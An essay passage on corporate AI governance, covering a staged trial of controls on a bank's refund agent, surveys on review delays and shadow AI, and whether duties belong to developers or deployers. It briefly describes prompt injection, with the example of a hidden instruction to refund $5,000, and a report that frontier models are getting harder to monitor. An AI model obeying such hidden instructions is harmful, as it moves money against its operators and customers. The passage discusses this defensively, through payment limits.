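A company could learn much more by introducing controls in stages. Suppose the bank runs its refund agent in 24 regional service centres. It draws lots to divide them into four groups of six, then gives one group the new controls each quarter, so every centre has them within a year. It draws lots because managers might otherwise start with the best-run centres or the most troubled ones.

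Every month, checkers examine 400 random cases from each centre without knowing which centres have the controls. That keeps the counting equally thorough everywhere. Suppose the error rate was 2% in all the centres before the trial. In the second quarter, it is 1.2% in the 12 centres with the controls and 1.7% in the 12 still waiting:

change with controls = 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 points
change without controls = 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 points
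estimated effect = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points

Of the 0.8-point fall in the error rate, 0.3 points happened without the controls, perhaps because the vendor improved the model, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the controls' effect. With 14,400 cases checked in each group that quarter, the bank would find about 173 errors with the controls and 245 without. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, unless the centres already differed a lot from each other.

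The trial would cost little, since the bank has to introduce the controls in some order. But it couldn't show whether they prevent rare disasters, and it couldn't test a chief AI officer or a board committee, which affect all the centres at once. Testing those would require many companies. If EqualAI's governance course had more applicants than places, EqualAI could help by drawing lots for which companies went first and comparing the two groups' error rates a year later. Nobody seems to have published a trial of either kind.

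### Delay and spending

OneTrust, which sells governance software, and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers in June and July 2026, all at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year.

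This threshold is very low, so a company with 40 projects, one of which needed an extra form, would count the same as a company where every project had stopped. Governance is also meant to cause some delay, such as when a review holds back a faulty agent. OneTrust gains if companies believe both that they need governance and that their current approach is too slow.

More worryingly, a third of the survey's respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. In those companies, slow governance had helped create shadow AI, one of the things it was supposed to prevent.

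Other surveys don't clearly separate the effects of too much governance from those of too little. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, found that 46% of US business leaders named governance or compliance barriers as the top reason why AI projects underperformed, according to Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*. Grant Thornton blames companies for expanding AI without a governance structure, though the finding could also be read as a complaint about red tape. In AvePoint's 2025 survey of 775 leaders, 85.7% had slowed their AI rollouts. *AI Progress Hits Pause* (Apostol, 2025) gives the main causes as inaccurate output and worries about data security, which might have delayed those projects even without any review.

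Figures on spending are scarcer. OneTrust's *Organizations are spending almost 40% more time on AI risk YoY* (2025) drew on 1,250 governance executives in North America and Europe. Its 2026 successor forecasts that workloads and budgets will keep growing, according to Pogorelec's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026). A 40% rise could be small or large in absolute terms, depending on how much time organizations spent before.

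*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) describes how governance delays arose at a large financial company, given the pseudonym FinCo. After staff began using unapproved AI tools, FinCo spent almost a year writing a policy with hundreds of people, and the policy was out of date when they finished. Regional committees met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to review high-risk ones. A low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Staff needed two sign-offs to use an internal chatbot that FinCo had built for safe experiments. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and shadow AI spread more widely than before.

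Whether six months is too long depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the bank's refund agent would save $20,000 a week, so a 26-week review costs $520,000. If the review lowers the chance of a $600,000 mistake by ten percentage points, it is worth $60,000, or three weeks of delay. If the agent can also read the whole customer database, and the review lowers the chance of an average data breach by the same ten points, it is worth another $499,000, or almost 25 more weeks. The ten points are a guess, and a real bank would have to guess too, but the comparison shows why it is wasteful to put every proposal through the same queue.

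### Governance that stays on paper

Mark Neely, a governance adviser in Sydney, thinks much of what companies call governance is only documentation. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) draws on a US survey of 202 senior AI executives at large public companies, which EY (2026) released in September. Almost all of the companies (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems, and 47% had bypassed governance to deploy something faster. More than a third had suffered an AI incident with material harm, and nearly all of these companies must have had a policy, since almost every company surveyed did.

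Governance staff often lack the power to stop unsafe projects. In an EY poll of 500 technology leaders, only half of the companies let their ethics and governance leaders do so, and 85% of respondents put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting (Quinn, *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?*).

The September survey also offers evidence that formal reviews are more than paperwork. Among organisations that put AI deployments through one, 92% found problems, and Neely says the reviews changed decisions about deployment. Even the 47% figure is slightly encouraging, because people have no need to bypass a policy unless it restricts them.

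Neely suggests asking when a review last changed a deployment decision. This is a good test, but companies apply it to themselves and may not publish an unflattering answer. Voluntary governance is also weakest where the harm costs the company nothing, as with the customers who gave up on their $30 refunds. The objection is largely right in such cases, and an outside auditor or regulator has more reason than the company to investigate.

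### Models that deployers cannot inspect

Another objection builds on Vogel's own remark that deployers may not have seen the data behind a model. If they can't inspect or fix what they buy, the duties should arguably fall on developers, or on regulators who can compel developers to cooperate. Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry testing body and the four nonprofits' lawsuit over AI agents both put the burden on developers.

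Efficiency is another argument for this, because a developer can fix a flaw once for every customer, while a thousand banks would each have to discover it and work around it. Some of the most expensive incidents in IBM's study exploited the model itself. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, cost an average of $5.89 million.

But deployers decide what a model can access. Faulty cloud settings around AI systems cost an average of $5.25 million in the same study, and no developer could have corrected those settings from outside. A hidden instruction to refund $5,000 achieves little if the payment system rejects anything above $200. Deployers can set such limits to reduce the damage when an attack succeeds, which developers can make less likely.

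In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. This is a reason for deployers to rely less on watching a model or asking it to explain itself, and more on limits that hold whatever the model does. It also strengthens the case for placing duties on developers. If a government institute that specialises in testing AI finds oversight difficult, a bank's compliance department, with far less expertise, can't be expected to make up for a developer's poor testing.

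### Slow reviews and small firms

Van der Meulen and colleagues argue against heavy review but do not want to abolish governance. A governance leader at another large financial firm told them, "The biggest risk is that we move too slowly", because others with less concern for clients would fill the gap. Delaying a useful tool by six months also harms people. If the bank's agent blocks stolen cards faster than its call centre does, some customers lose money during every week of the review.

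They propose matching the level of review to the risk. One highly regulated organisation they studied gave full committee review only to high-risk projects. Medium-risk projects could go ahead on platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk projects using approved tools needed no committee review. The organisation later rechecked approved projects in case their risk had grown. They also report that organisations with well-developed light policies halved the average time for complex decisions. This finding has the same weakness as EY's, because companies that decide quickly may also be better run in other ways.

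Light review also carries risks. Greg Macatee, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told CIO Dive that companies that approve everything have a much lower chance of success. Sorting projects by risk also depends on honest descriptions, and a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its refund agent as an internal experiment to get a lighter review.

The burden on small firms is plausible, but these surveys can't measure it, because OneTrust left out organisations with revenue below $100 million and EY's 2025 survey left out those below $1 billion. A governance manager who costs $150,000 a year would take up 0.015% of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion, but 3% at one with $5 million. If a law or a large customer demanded the same committees and reports from both, the small firm might give up on AI or ignore the requirements.

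A small company doesn't need the same committees as a large one, as EqualAI accepts in its playbook. A shop with five staff and one AI agent that handles refunds might take an afternoon to set a spending limit in the payment system and agree who can switch the agent off.
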